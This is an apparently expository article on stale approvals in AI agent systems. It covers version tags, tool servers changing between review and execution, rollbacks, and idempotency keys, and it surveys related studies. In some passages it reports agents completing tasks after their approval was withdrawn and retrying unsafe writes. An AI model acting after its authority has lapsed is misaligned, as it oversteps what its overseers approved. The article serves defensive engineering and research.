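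Software that runs approved actions often doesn't check whether anything has changed since the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined two agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, and found that neither rereads the approval policy or any outside data when it carries out an approved call. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security flaws, since fixed, in which agent products did something that an approval didn't cover. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product had tied the approval too loosely to the action. In the other five, something had changed. For example, after a user approved the command `sh ./script.sh`, the agent OpenClaw would run it even if someone had since rewritten the script.

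### The chance of a change during the wait

*Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that checks on AI agents usually don't estimate how long an approval will remain valid. A simple model gives a rough idea. Suppose each record changes at random at an average rate λ, independently of the others. The chance that one record stays the same during a wait Δ is exp(−λΔ). The chance that all n records stay the same is that number multiplied by itself n times, so

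P(at least one change) = 1 − exp(−nλΔ)

If 200 records each change once every 30 days on average, and execution starts six hours (0.25 days) after review, the expected number of changes in between is nλΔ = 200 × (1/30) × 0.25, or about 1.67. The chance of at least one change is about 81%. It would be about 10% with 12 records and the same wait, or about 2% with 200 records and a five-minute wait.

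Real records don't change independently. For example, many customers pay at the end of the month, and a nightly job may update every invoice at once. If changes come in clusters, the chance that nothing changes during the wait is higher than the formula gives, but a single cluster can affect much of the plan.

Most changes, such as a customer correcting a phone number or a colleague filing a scanned letter, probably wouldn't have altered the reviewer's decision. If only a fraction q of changes would have, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−qnλΔ). With q at 5%, the chance in the example falls from 81% to 8%.

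However, the reviewer doesn't know q and can't know at 9:00 which changes will happen by 15:00. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell which changes mattered. A new note on an invoice is harmless unless it records that the company has given the customer another month to pay.

### Agents that act on old observations

Researchers have only recently begun to study this problem in AI agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on how safely agents carry out actions, only two of which address the problem.

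Lilienthal and Hong (2025) introduced a benchmark named TOCTOU-Bench in *Mind the Gap*. They started with 97 tasks from an existing benchmark, in which agents use simulated banking, chat, travel and office tools. They removed tasks about prompt injection (hidden instructions in the data) and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task and labelled the task vulnerable if an earlier call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. For example, a task that reads a calendar and then books a free slot would qualify. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable.

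Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures with an agent based on GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for pairs of tools that could form a risky check and use. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those the agent produced. It judged the pairs from the tools' descriptions alone, without considering the user's request.
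- Merging risky pairs into single tools cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the chat tasks, because the model no longer had to think between them.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. A run counts as vulnerable if a change could have caused harm, whether or not it did. If each task ran once, the drop is from eight tasks to five, which could easily be chance. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why the share started at only 12% when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable.

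The result for merged tools is the most relevant to code-based plans, because a script also runs from one line to the next without waiting for a model and so has the same short gaps. But if someone reviews the script first, it may rely on data that is hours old when it starts.

The other study is about agents that use a web browser. The page may change during the several seconds an agent spends thinking between looking at it and clicking. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (*Atomicity for Agents*, March 2026) tested 10 open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. On some pages the layout changed, so an advertisement might appear where the agent was about to click. On others the data changed. One task was to buy a plane ticket if it cost at most $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was thinking. In a third group, a login code or puzzle expired.

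All 10 agents failed every test with changed data or an expired code. Three agents handled the layout changes, because they selected a button by its identity in the page's code rather than by its position on the screen. Selecting the right button didn't help with the plane ticket, because the price had changed. An invoice identifier in a script has the same limitation, since it leads to the right invoice whether or not the customer has paid.

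Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents that recorded changes to the page while the agent was thinking and, if it found any, cancelled the action and alerted the user. The agent had failed in all 14 cases without the check, but made no such mistake in 10 runs of each case with it. A warning in the agent's instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference.

The check still left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click. When Jiang and colleagues deliberately timed page changes to hit this gap, they succeeded in two or three of 1,000 attempts, depending on the timing method. The check also stops the agent for harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could close the gap completely by accepting an action together with a precondition, which must still be true when the browser carries out the action.

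### Preconditions

Web services have had such a mechanism for years. IETF's *RFC 7232* (2014), part of an earlier version of the HTTP standard, defines conditional requests, partly to prevent one client from accidentally overwriting another's work. For an invoice, the exchange would go as follows:

1. The caller reads the invoice. Along with the data, the server returns an ETag, a label for the current version of the record, such as `"v17"`.
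2. The caller requests the cancellation and includes the line `If-Match: "v17"`.
3. The server compares this tag with the invoice's current one. If they match, it cancels the invoice. If they don't, it changes nothing and returns error 412, "Precondition Failed".

http.dev's *If-Match* gives the general name for this method, optimistic concurrency control. Nobody locks the invoice during the wait, so customers can still pay it, and the caller learns of a conflict only when it tries to write. The server has to compare the tags and make the change as one indivisible step. Otherwise a payment could arrive between the two.

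Suppose the billing toolkit accepts the tag as an argument named `if_match`. Then the line `billing.cancel_invoice(id=inv.id)` can be rewritten like this:

```python
changed = []
for inv in approved:              # the 12 invoices the reviewer saw
    try:
        billing.cancel_invoice(id=inv.id, if_match=inv.tag)
    except PreconditionFailed:
        changed.append(inv.id)    # leave it alone and report it
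        continue
    text = "We have cancelled invoice " + inv.number + "."
    mail.send(to=inv.email, body=text)
```

If a customer has paid one of the invoices, the server rejects that cancellation, and the script skips the email and moves on to the next invoice. Without the `except` lines, the first rejection would stop the script partway through the list.

The protection depends on when the software read the tag. Here, `approved` holds the tags from the time of the review, so they cover the whole time between review and execution. If the script fetched new tags when it started, they would cover only the gap between that read and the write. If an invoice changed at noon, the script would fetch its new tag at 15:00, and the server would accept the write.

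Who supplies the tag also matters. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, had small open models propose actions such as deleting a file or granting a role, then replayed the proposals on a PostgreSQL database while other changes took place. When the database checked the version number that the model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 44% of its proposals. Sometimes the record had since advanced to that number, so the check passed. When the software around the model kept the number from the original read, there were no unsafe writes in the same tests. The program running a code-based plan should therefore fill in the tags, or at least compare them with its own records.

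### Services without preconditions

Many services don't support this check. The current HTTP standard says a server must evaluate an `If-Match` condition, but Thomson (2025) explained on an IETF mailing list that this applies only to servers that choose to support it, and that most don't. A server without support may ignore the condition and carry out the write. The script would look protected to a reviewer, but every cancellation would succeed.

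Some companies have a stricter rule. Under the web service design guidelines published by Infusionsoft, a business software company, a server should return an error if it receives a condition it doesn't support. Other services need to be tested on a disposable record, just as an unfamiliar dry-run option does. If a write with a deliberately wrong tag succeeds, the service ignores the condition.

### Changes outside the record

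A tag normally covers one record, but the reviewer may have approved a cancellation based on several. Suppose the billing service stores disputes separately from invoices. If a customer disputes invoice 1042 after the review, the invoice record doesn't change, so the tag still matches and the server cancels the invoice.

Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards of this general kind, which the conditions they had written for each action did not cover. Checking the record's version stopped the three that also changed the record but missed the other two, in which only a separate table had changed.

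One of these involved deleting a file that nothing else was using. Zheng and colleagues tried to fix it by having the deletion first check for references to the file. This worked if the reference already existed when the deletion began. But in all 100 trials in which another program was adding a reference at the same moment, the deletion went ahead. The deletion stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock before they started. Usually only the service's owner can arrange that, because it requires changing every program that adds references.

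*HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) would make the service responsible for this. The tag would have to cover all the data that could make a write unsafe, and the server would have to refuse any protected write without a tag. If one request changed several records, the server would have to check them together. The proposal is one person's draft and not a standard.

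The approval can also change. If a manager withdraws permission for the cancellations at noon, no invoice changes and every tag still matches. Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond when an approval, or a fact it depends on, changes in the middle of a task. Without notice of the change, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed the task without authority in 30 of 36 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25. With a notice, Sonnet did so in none and Sol in one. A running script has no model to read such a notice, so the server or the script has to check whether the approval still stands. An invoice's tag also doesn't cover the handler, which the service's developers may replace during the wait.

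### Refusals for harmless changes

A version tag changes whenever its record does, even if the change doesn't matter. In the example with 200 records, there is an 81% chance that at least one changes during the wait. If any change sends the whole plan back for another six-hour review, only 19% of reviews will end with a plan that can run, so the plan will need more than five reviews on average. Skipping the changed records is much more efficient, since it leaves only one or two of the 200 for the next review.

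The request could also check a condition instead of a version. For example, it could tell the server to cancel the invoice only if its status is still "overdue" and the amount due is still $180. A corrected phone number wouldn't block this request, but a payment would. Some databases, including DynamoDB, accept such conditions.

Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on changes they had designed to be harmless. The version check blocked 80% of the actions and the condition check blocked none. By design, four-fifths of the harmless changes in the test affected the record itself, so the 80% isn't an estimate for real systems. Neither method allowed an unsafe write when the stated conditions covered the danger. But a version check can also catch a change that nobody wrote a condition for.

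A refusal should also help the client or reviewer decide what to do next. *412 Precondition Failed* notes that a client can ask for the record's current state, which would let a reviewer see what has changed. The explanation greatly affects whether an agent retries. In Zheng and colleagues' tests where every retry was unsafe, models retried 48% of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and received a possibly outdated copy of the record, but 1.6% of the time when they learned which condition had failed and the current value.

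### Fixed lists and fresh queries

The original loop runs a fresh query, so it doesn't act on an old list, but it may cancel invoices that the reviewer never saw.

| Change during the wait | Fixed list | Fixed list with version tags | Fresh query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer pays an approved invoice | The script tries to cancel it | The server refuses | The invoice is no longer on the list |
| Another invoice becomes overdue | The script leaves it alone | The script leaves it alone | The script cancels it without review |
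| A colleague corrects a phone number on an approved invoice | The script cancels it | The server refuses | The script cancels it |
| A customer opens a dispute, stored separately | The script cancels the invoice | The script cancels the invoice | The script cancels the invoice, unless the service no longer lists it as overdue |

For cancellations, the fixed list is usually safer. The next plan can cancel any invoice the list misses, but a customer may read the email about a wrong cancellation before anyone corrects it.

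A script can combine the two methods by keeping the approved list and reading each invoice again just before cancelling it:

```python
for old in approved:
    now = billing.get_invoice(id=old.id)
    if now.status != "overdue" or now.amount_due != old.amount_due:
        changed.append(old.id)
        continue
    billing.cancel_invoice(id=now.id, if_match=now.tag)
```

The comparison covers the six-hour wait, and the reviewer can see which facts it tests. The new tag covers the short gap between the read and the cancellation. Harmless changes during the wait no longer cause refusals, and changes during the gap are very rare. If the gap is a fifth of a second, then by the same formula a change would occur in about one of every 65,000 runs with 200 invoices. If a service ignores tags, the comparison still works and only the gap is unprotected. This approach requires one extra read for each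 invoice.

For some tasks, leaving a record out is the greater danger. If a plan disables every account whose password has leaked, a list made that morning would leave accounts exposed if their passwords leaked later in the day. Running a fresh query at execution suits that task better, with a limit on how many accounts the script may disable before it stops and asks for approval.

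## Services and tools that change between review and execution

Version tags don't cover the server code that handles a call. If the billing company installs new server software at noon, the cancellation sent at 15:00 may do something different from what it would have done at 9:00, even though the script, the arguments and the tag are the same.

### A reversed default

The last line of the invoice script, `github.create_repository(name="billing-archive")`, leaves out the optional field that makes a repository private. GitHub's MCP server used to create a public repository in that case. *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) changed the default to private because agents could otherwise expose source code and its history by accident. GitHub (2026) published version 1.4.0 on June 17, two days after accepting the change.

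The new default is safer, but the same line now has opposite effects on versions 1.3 and 1.4. Suppose a reviewer reads the version 1.4 description at 9:00, sees that leaving out the field makes the repository private, and approves the script. At noon, the team that runs the company's copy of the server finds a fault in version 1.4 and rolls back to 1.3. When the script runs at 15:00, it creates a public repository, and anyone can read the billing code once the company uploads it.

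Kim and Kang reproduced this reversal with the two unmodified releases. They recorded the request each release would have sent to GitHub, without creating any real repositories.

The mismatch can also occur without a rollback. Large services run several copies of a server and often update them one at a time. Kim and Kang ran two copies of each version behind a program that distributed requests at random. Whenever a call based on the version 1.4 description reached a version 1.3 copy, it produced a request for a public repository. An attacker who controlled the routing could cause this deliberately without changing the call or its approval.

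Even an announced update can change what a pending call does. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a call to a made-up tool. While the call was waiting for permission, the server changed a default and announced that its tools had changed. The application kept the call as written, and all 12 calls delayed this way had the new effect.

### Different behaviour behind the same description

In the GitHub case, a program could have noticed the rollback by rereading the description, because the two versions describe the field differently. Other changes don't alter the description, so rereading it wouldn't reveal them.

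DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases, has a read-only mode, but a flaw in version 0.22.2 let some commands change the database anyway. Version 0.22.6 rejects those commands, though its tool description is the same. When Kim and Kang sent an identical command to each version five times, the newer version rejected it every time and the older one changed the database every time. A reviewer who relied on read-only mode would get no warning if a rollback restored the flaw.

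What a handler returns can depend as much on its environment as on its code. Kim and Kang had a model request the task list in an empty OpenClaw session. After a reconnection, the same request reached another session and returned a task stored there.

### Binding a call to its handler

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the handler whose description the agent read. It works in five steps:

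1. When the agent writes a call, the host records the tool description and the exact handler behind it, including its configuration.
2. The host also records what the approval allows. For the last line of the invoice script, this might be to create one repository named "billing-archive" that is no more visible than private.
3. If the operator has already registered a replacement handler, a checking program works out what it would do with these exact arguments. If every effect falls within the limits, the host records that handler as the call's only permitted successor.
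4. When the call is due to run, a gateway sends it to the original handler if that is still available. The gateway uses the successor only after the original has finished its remaining work and retired.
5. Just before the call takes effect, a final check confirms that the program about to carry it out is the one on record.

The check in the third step depends on two conditions:

actual effects ⊆ predicted effects ⊆ permitted effects

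The program can verify that the predicted effects fall within the permitted ones, but not that the prediction covers everything the handler does. For that it relies on a profile, a description of one path through the handler's code that a person has written and reviewed.

Nobody can add a successor after the agent has written the call. In one test, version 1.4 retired and version 1.5 was a safe replacement. All three calls ran if the host had recorded 1.5 in advance, but none ran if the same evidence arrived later. Kim and Kang rule out later additions because they would extend what the reviewer approved. They accept that an organisation could instead approve any future handler that stays within the permitted effects. That would avoid repeated reviews, but the reviewer would be trusting later checks of handlers that don't exist yet.

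Kim and Kang compared their method with simpler rules on six pending calls. Three of the calls set `private` to true and three omitted it. All six had been approved under version 1.4, which was then retired, leaving only version 1.3.

| Rule | Calls with `private` set to true | Calls without it | Calls that need a new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning: only version 1.4 may run them | None ran | None ran | 6 |
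| Release-wide refusal: version 1.3 may not run any of them | None ran | None ran | 6 |
| Release-wide approval: version 1.3 may run all of them | All 3 ran, private | All 3 ran, public | 0 |
| Kim and Kang's method | All 3 ran, private | None ran | 3 |

The six calls consisted of two distinct calls, each repeated three times. The test shows that judging each call separately instead of a whole release can be useful, but not how often this would avoid a review in practice.

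The method needs the source code of each handler it checks, and someone has to write and review a profile for every path it covers. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles for servers from four products and applied them to 32 releases. The profiles worked without changes on 29. DBHub's developers had reorganised their code in the other three, so the program referred those to a person. Kim and Kang chose releases on both sides of known changes, so 29 of 32 isn't a general success rate.

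Every call must also pass through a gateway the organisation trusts. The gateway stops all calls if its records are unavailable. In a test on three cloud machines, it added about 10 milliseconds to each call when calls ran one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the system handled 63% as many requests as it did without protection.

The GitHub profile covers the MCP server only up to the request it sends. The method wouldn't detect a change in how GitHub handles that request.

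Kim and Kang's method is also difficult to apply to code-based plans, because it checks calls whose arguments are already known. In the original invoice loop, `inv.id` has no value until the script runs, so the host couldn't check a successor for each cancellation at review time. The method would work much better for a plan that lists 12 specific cancellations.

### How often registry entries change

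How much these failures matter depends partly on how often services change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, for 89 days from the end of April 2026. Each entry includes a description of up to 100 characters and a version number. Over the 89 days, the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966.

On a typical day, about 1.47% of the entries changed in some way. A common way to turn a daily rate r into a forecast for t days is to compound it:

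share changed = 1 − (1 − r)^t

The figure for 30 days is 35.8%. Bharti then counted how many of the servers listed on a given day had changed by the end of each period.

| Period | Predicted by compounding | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% |

The 30-day figure is the most reliable. Three separate 30-day periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%, whereas the 89-day figure comes only from the small early registry.

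Compounding fails because it assumes that every server is equally likely to change each day. If one of 100 servers changes every day and the other 99 never change, the daily rate is 1%, so compounding predicts that 26% will have changed after 30 days. Only 1% will have, because the same server changed all 30 times.

The real registry is a milder version of this. Among servers with enough observations, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. In total, 4,652 servers changed a combined 15,805 times.

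The error is small over short periods, when few servers have had time to change twice. For a plan that waits six hours, the simple estimate of about 0.4% per server is a reasonable average, but an approval that lasts for months needs a direct measurement. The average is also a poor predictor for any particular server. New servers change most often. Among those that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 7 in the tenth.

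Watching only the servers that have changed most in the past is not enough. Bharti ranked servers by their earlier changes and rechecked the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had any earlier description changes to rank. It also missed all newly added servers, which made up about half of those whose descriptions changed. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its description changes, with occasional checks of the whole registry.

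### Changes in tools and their responses

Registry entries are a poor guide to whether a tool's behaviour has changed. A developer can rewrite a handler without editing the entry, or release a new version that changes nothing that matters to a caller. Only 3.3% of the descriptions changed within 30 days.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the same registry. Just over half had changed their description, software packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, where the text or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these servers had reworded a description, which may not affect any call. The figures exclude servers with only one version, and about 21% of all servers in the registry had changed.

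More seriously, 370 of the 8,900 servers (4.2%) moved their service to a different host while keeping their registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but an installed client receives no notice and can't distinguish a move from a takeover. The registry also stores no tool definitions, so its history can't show when a tool gained an argument or changed a default.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,273 published versions of 515 servers and compared each server's original tools with its latest release. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. The modifications include reworded descriptions, and both percentages cover whole release histories of different lengths, so they don't measure how often tools change while a plan waits a few hours.

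Liu and colleagues also tested 1,869 hosted servers every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. A server that has stopped working is easier to notice than one that has changed, but it can still stop a script after some of the script's writes have taken effect.

Updates can also confuse agents that choose their calls as they go. Liu and colleagues had a language model make realistic changes to 123 servers and found that the task scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 14.4%. In one task, the agent had to find trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names, and the agent found every train. After a new description mentioned another tool for looking up station codes, the agent used that tool, searched only two stations and missed trains. A fixed script that passed the city names would probably have been unaffected, because the ticket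 tool still accepted them. So a script is less likely than a step-by-step agent to be affected by new wording, but it can't adapt when a tool disappears.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured live responses. They installed exact versions of 16 servers, sent test calls to 59 tools and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. They called only tools that read data. Seven tools gave responses that differed by more than their normal variation, although no server's version number had changed:

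- Three weather tools returned new weather, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon documentation drifted gradually. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), its responses were 0.10 from the originals after one day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00 after 55 days. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the online service it queries, but they didn't find the exact cause.
- Three tools changed after a reinstallation. Their servers had the same version numbers, but a library they used could be any version within a wide range. The new copy worded its error messages differently.

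None of these changes suggests malice, and the differences in the three weather tools came from changed data rather than changed code. The documentation tool matters most to a reviewer because its version number remained accurate while the service behind it returned increasingly different answers.

### Updates that widen an approval

Developers often call an update compatible if every old call is still valid. Such an update protects existing programs, but an approval given before it may no longer make sense.

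*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) examined 604 releases of 39 MCP servers and found 580 compatible changes to tools' input schemas. Of these, 412 let a caller send something that the old schema didn't provide for. Many additions are harmless, such as a limit on the number of results, but at least 76 of the changes added or widened an argument that determines what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. These cases came from only a few servers, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for MCP servers in general.

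Desktop Commander lets an agent run commands on a computer. Version 0.1.34 accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also accepted `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. A company's rule might block dangerous commands written for one shell, but after the update the agent could choose another, in which the same text might mean something else.

An approved script is less exposed to this problem because it can't start using an argument it doesn't contain. It can still be affected if the new argument has a default that changes the old behaviour, or if the script copies its arguments from remote data. A standing approval, where a user allows a tool once and the agent keeps calling it, is more dangerous. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products and could determine how six behaved when a tool's schema widened. None of the six asked for approval again. VS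 Code, for example, identifies a tool by its name, so the old approval still applies.

### Pinning, hashing and explicit arguments

Version pinning means installing one exact version of a server and refusing to run any other. If the company had pinned version 1.4.0 of GitHub's server, the last line of the invoice script couldn't have run on version 1.3. Developers also need to pin the libraries, which they can do with a lockfile that lists the exact version of each one. A lockfile would probably have prevented the three changes that Chen and colleagues saw after reinstalling.

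Pinning also preserves flaws. A company that had pinned DBHub 0.22.2 would still have a read-only mode that allowed writes. Each security update therefore needs a new pin and another review of any calls in pending plans that depend on the updated tool.

The program that runs a plan can store a hash (a short fingerprint of a text) of each tool's definition at review time and compare it with a new hash just before execution. The hash should cover the input schema. Ameur and colleagues tested a scanner that hashed only descriptions, and it gave no warning when a schema widened.

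Hashing would reveal the difference between versions 1.3 and 1.4 of GitHub's server, but not the change in DBHub's behaviour. It can also fail during a gradual update, because one copy of the server may supply the definition while another carries out the call.

Many changes that alter a tool definition's hash are harmless. In the releases that Ameur and colleagues studied, requiring approval after any change to an existing tool's definition would have meant 2,004 approvals, 807 of them for changes only to a title or description. Requiring it after every schema change would have meant 1,197. Their own rule, which requires approval only when a schema might allow something new, needed 645, about half as many. But under that rule a narrower schema needs no approval, even if the handler's behaviour changed in the same update. For a single plan that waits a few hours, the simple hash is probably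 good enough, since tool definitions will rarely change in that time.

Passing arguments explicitly is the easiest protection. With `private=True`, the last line of the invoice script requests a private repository on both versions of GitHub's server. The reviewer can also see the choice in the script without looking up the default.

This protects only the choices the script spells out. In one of Kim and Kang's tests, instructions led the model to fill in safe values, but nine of the 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one the model had read about. An older handler may also not support a field. Microsoft's Azure server added an option to close a new data store to the public internet and made closed the default. The previous release had no such option and always left the store open, so an explicit value might not help after a rollback.

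The script can check the result before anything depends on it:

```python
github.create_repository(name="billing-archive", private=True)
repo = github.get_repository(name="billing-archive")
if repo.private is not True:
    raise RuntimeError("The repository is not private")
```

If this check comes before the company uploads any code, a wrong setting exposes only an empty repository and its name.

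### Services hosted by someone else

A client can pin software that it installs, but not software on another company's servers. Some providers let callers request a particular version of an interface, but they still decide what code runs behind it. If a pinned MCP server on the client's own machine passes requests to an outside service, as GitHub's does, that service can still change.

Hashing works with a hosted MCP server because any client can request the tool definitions again. The client can also record the server's address and stop if the address changes, as Kraishan recommends. These checks rely on the provider to describe its tools accurately. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't require a server to prove its identity or the integrity of its content.

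A client can use explicit arguments and check the result with any service that supports them. It can also repeat a set of test calls before running a plan, as Chen and colleagues did. In a trial with 16 tasks, they replaced some tools with altered copies, which gave the agent wrong values in 15 tasks. Test calls before each use reduced this to nine tasks. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the altered behaviour. Test calls also can't reveal an effect that never appears in a response, and a client can't safely test `cancel_invoice` on real invoices.

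Only the provider can apply Kim and Kang's method in full to a hosted service, because a client has neither the source code nor control over which handler receives a call. Suppose the billing company changes `cancel_invoice` so that it also closes the customer's account. If the tool's definition stays the same, the client can't detect the change by hashing it, and the call may have no argument that keeps the account open. The script could limit the damage to one customer by cancelling one invoice, reading that customer's account and stopping if it had closed, but only if someone had thought to include that check.

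## Lost replies, retries and idempotency

Even if nothing has changed since the review, the network can fail during a call. Suppose the script asks the billing service to cancel invoice 1042, waits 30 seconds and hears nothing. The call ends with a timeout error, which shows only that no reply arrived in time. At least three things could have happened:

- The request never reached the billing service, so the invoice is still open.
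- The service cancelled the invoice, but the network lost the reply.
- The request is still in a queue, and the service will cancel the invoice later. A write that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting is called a late commit.

An error message from the server can leave the outcome just as unclear. *Advanced error handling*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, tells developers to treat the outcome of a request as unknown if it returns error 500, the general code for a server fault. The operation may have had effects before the fault occurred.

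The caller then has to decide whether to send the request again. If the request was to email a customer, retrying might send a second copy, and giving up might leave the customer without any.

### At most once, at least once and exactly once

A caller that never retries a request gets at-most-once behaviour, meaning the effect happens once or not at all. A caller that retries until it receives a confirmation gets at-least-once behaviour, meaning the effect happens one or more times. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, part of AWS's advice on building reliable systems, describes both as relatively simple. People usually want an exactly-once effect, which is harder to guarantee.

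A request can take effect exactly once even if it is delivered to the server twice, as long as the second copy changes nothing. Brooker (2014) discusses queues that hand out tasks with external side effects, and suspects that no general solution exists for every kind of side effect. He writes that the simplest solution that works in practice is to design each task so that repeating it makes no difference.

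### Idempotent operations

An operation is idempotent if its intended effect is the same whether the server carries it out once or several times. If f is the change that the operation makes to the remote state s, then

f(f(s)) = f(s)

"Set the balance to 100" is idempotent because a balance of 70 becomes 100 the first time and stays at 100 the second time. "Add 10" is not, because it takes the balance from 70 to 80 and then to 90.

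Idempotent operations can still do harm. Repeating a `volumeDelete` request to Railway does no further damage, but the first request still destroys the data.

A repeated request can also overwrite a change made after the first one. Suppose a script sets a customer's credit limit to $100 at 15:00 and the reply gets lost. At 15:01 a colleague raises the limit to $250. At 15:02 the script retries and sets the limit back to $100. The formula doesn't rule this out, because it covers only repeats with no other change between them. The same error can happen without a retry if the original request commits late, after the colleague's change. A version tag sent with the request would prevent both errors.

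### Repeating the lines of the invoice script

The table shows what could happen if the server received each request in the invoice script twice.

| Line | Effect of a second copy |
|---|---|
| `list_invoices` | Nothing changes, although the second list may differ from the first |
| `text = ...` | None, because this line sends no request |
| `cancel_invoice` | The invoice stays cancelled, but the service may return an error or repeat other effects, such as a webhook |
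| `mail.send` | The customer receives two emails |
| `create_repository` | GitHub rejects a second repository with the same name in the same account |

Of the three writes, only `mail.send` is obviously not idempotent, but retrying the other two can also cause trouble. If GitHub creates the repository but the reply gets lost, a retry returns an error because the name is taken. The script might then stop and report a failure even though the repository exists.

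These answers depend on the service, so a reviewer needs its documentation or a reliable idempotent hint.

### How idempotency keys work

A service can make almost any write safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the caller sends with the request. The service carries out at most one request with a given label.

The caller has three jobs:

1. Before the first attempt, it creates one key for the intended action and saves it.
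2. It sends the same key and the same arguments with every attempt.
3. It stops when it receives a definite answer, or before the key expires.

The server does the rest. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, set out the cases in a draft standard for the IETF:

- If the key is new, the server carries out the request. It also has to save the key, and usually the result.
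- If the key belongs to a completed request with the same arguments, the server answers without acting again.
- If the first request is still running, the server returns error 409, "Conflict".
- If the arguments have changed, the server returns error 422. To detect this, it can store a fingerprint of the original arguments.

The server may delete old keys, and the draft requires it to publish its rules for doing so.

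Suppose the mail service accepts keys and the script sends an email with the key "plan-58-mail-1042". The service sends the email, saves the result under that key, and replies. If the reply gets lost, the script sends the same request again. The service finds the key and returns the saved result, so the customer receives one email.

The server has to check for the key and save it in one atomic step. Otherwise two copies of a request that arrive together could both find no key and both run. Brandur's *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* points out that this is easier if the handler changes only its own database, because one transaction can then cover both the key and the change. If the handler also contacts an outside mail server and crashes before recording the reply, it has no record of whether the email went out, which is the same problem the script had originally.

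### Differences between services

Callers need to know a service's exact rules for retries. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of the company's API saves the first response once execution has begun and returns it for every retry with the same key, even if it was a 500 error. After such an error, the caller has to look up the payment or other object to find out what happened. If the arguments fail validation, Stripe saves nothing and the caller can try again.

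Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a different rule for the newer interface. If a request fails or only partly succeeds, repeating it with the same key makes Stripe run the failed work again and return a new response.

The IETF draft has moved away from requiring a replay. The previous version, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), said that a repeated request should receive the earlier result, whether success or error. Under the October 2026 version, the response should be consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended. That wording seems to allow Stripe's newer rule as well, but it is still under discussion.

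Idempotency keys also last for different periods. Version 1 of Stripe's API keeps them for at least 24 hours, and version 2 recognises repeats for 30 days. A request that reuses a key after version 1 has deleted it counts as new, so Stripe advises callers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened before doing anything else. *Idempotency*, a documentation page from the payment company Checkout.com, gives a default of 24 hours for real payments and 120 seconds in the sandbox. With these defaults, a retry after five minutes would create a second payment in the sandbox but not in production.

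The rules for idempotency can differ between operations in the same service. AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* lists some operations that are always idempotent, including permanently shutting down a virtual machine, and others that are idempotent only if the caller supplies a token.

The name of the key also varies. Jena and colleagues list Stripe and Adyen among the companies that use a header named `Idempotency-Key`, but PayPal calls it `PayPal-Request-Id` and Square puts the key in the body of the request. Google's *Request identification*, a design guideline, recommends a field named `request_id`. The IETF draft warns that without prior knowledge of a server, a client "cannot assume the server will respect this request". A server might ignore a wrongly named key, as it might ignore a version tag, and carry out every copy of the request. A tester can check whether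 a server uses the key by trying to create a disposable record twice with the same key, then counting the records.

### Keys based on the time

The caller has to choose a key that stays the same for every attempt at one action and differs for every other action. Stripe suggests either a long random value or a value derived from a related object, such as a shopping cart's identifier.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate the key from the call itself:

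k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the request, and the timestamp bucket is the period in which the request is made. If each bucket lasts five minutes, all requests between 14:55 and 15:00 fall into one bucket, and those in the next five minutes fall into another.

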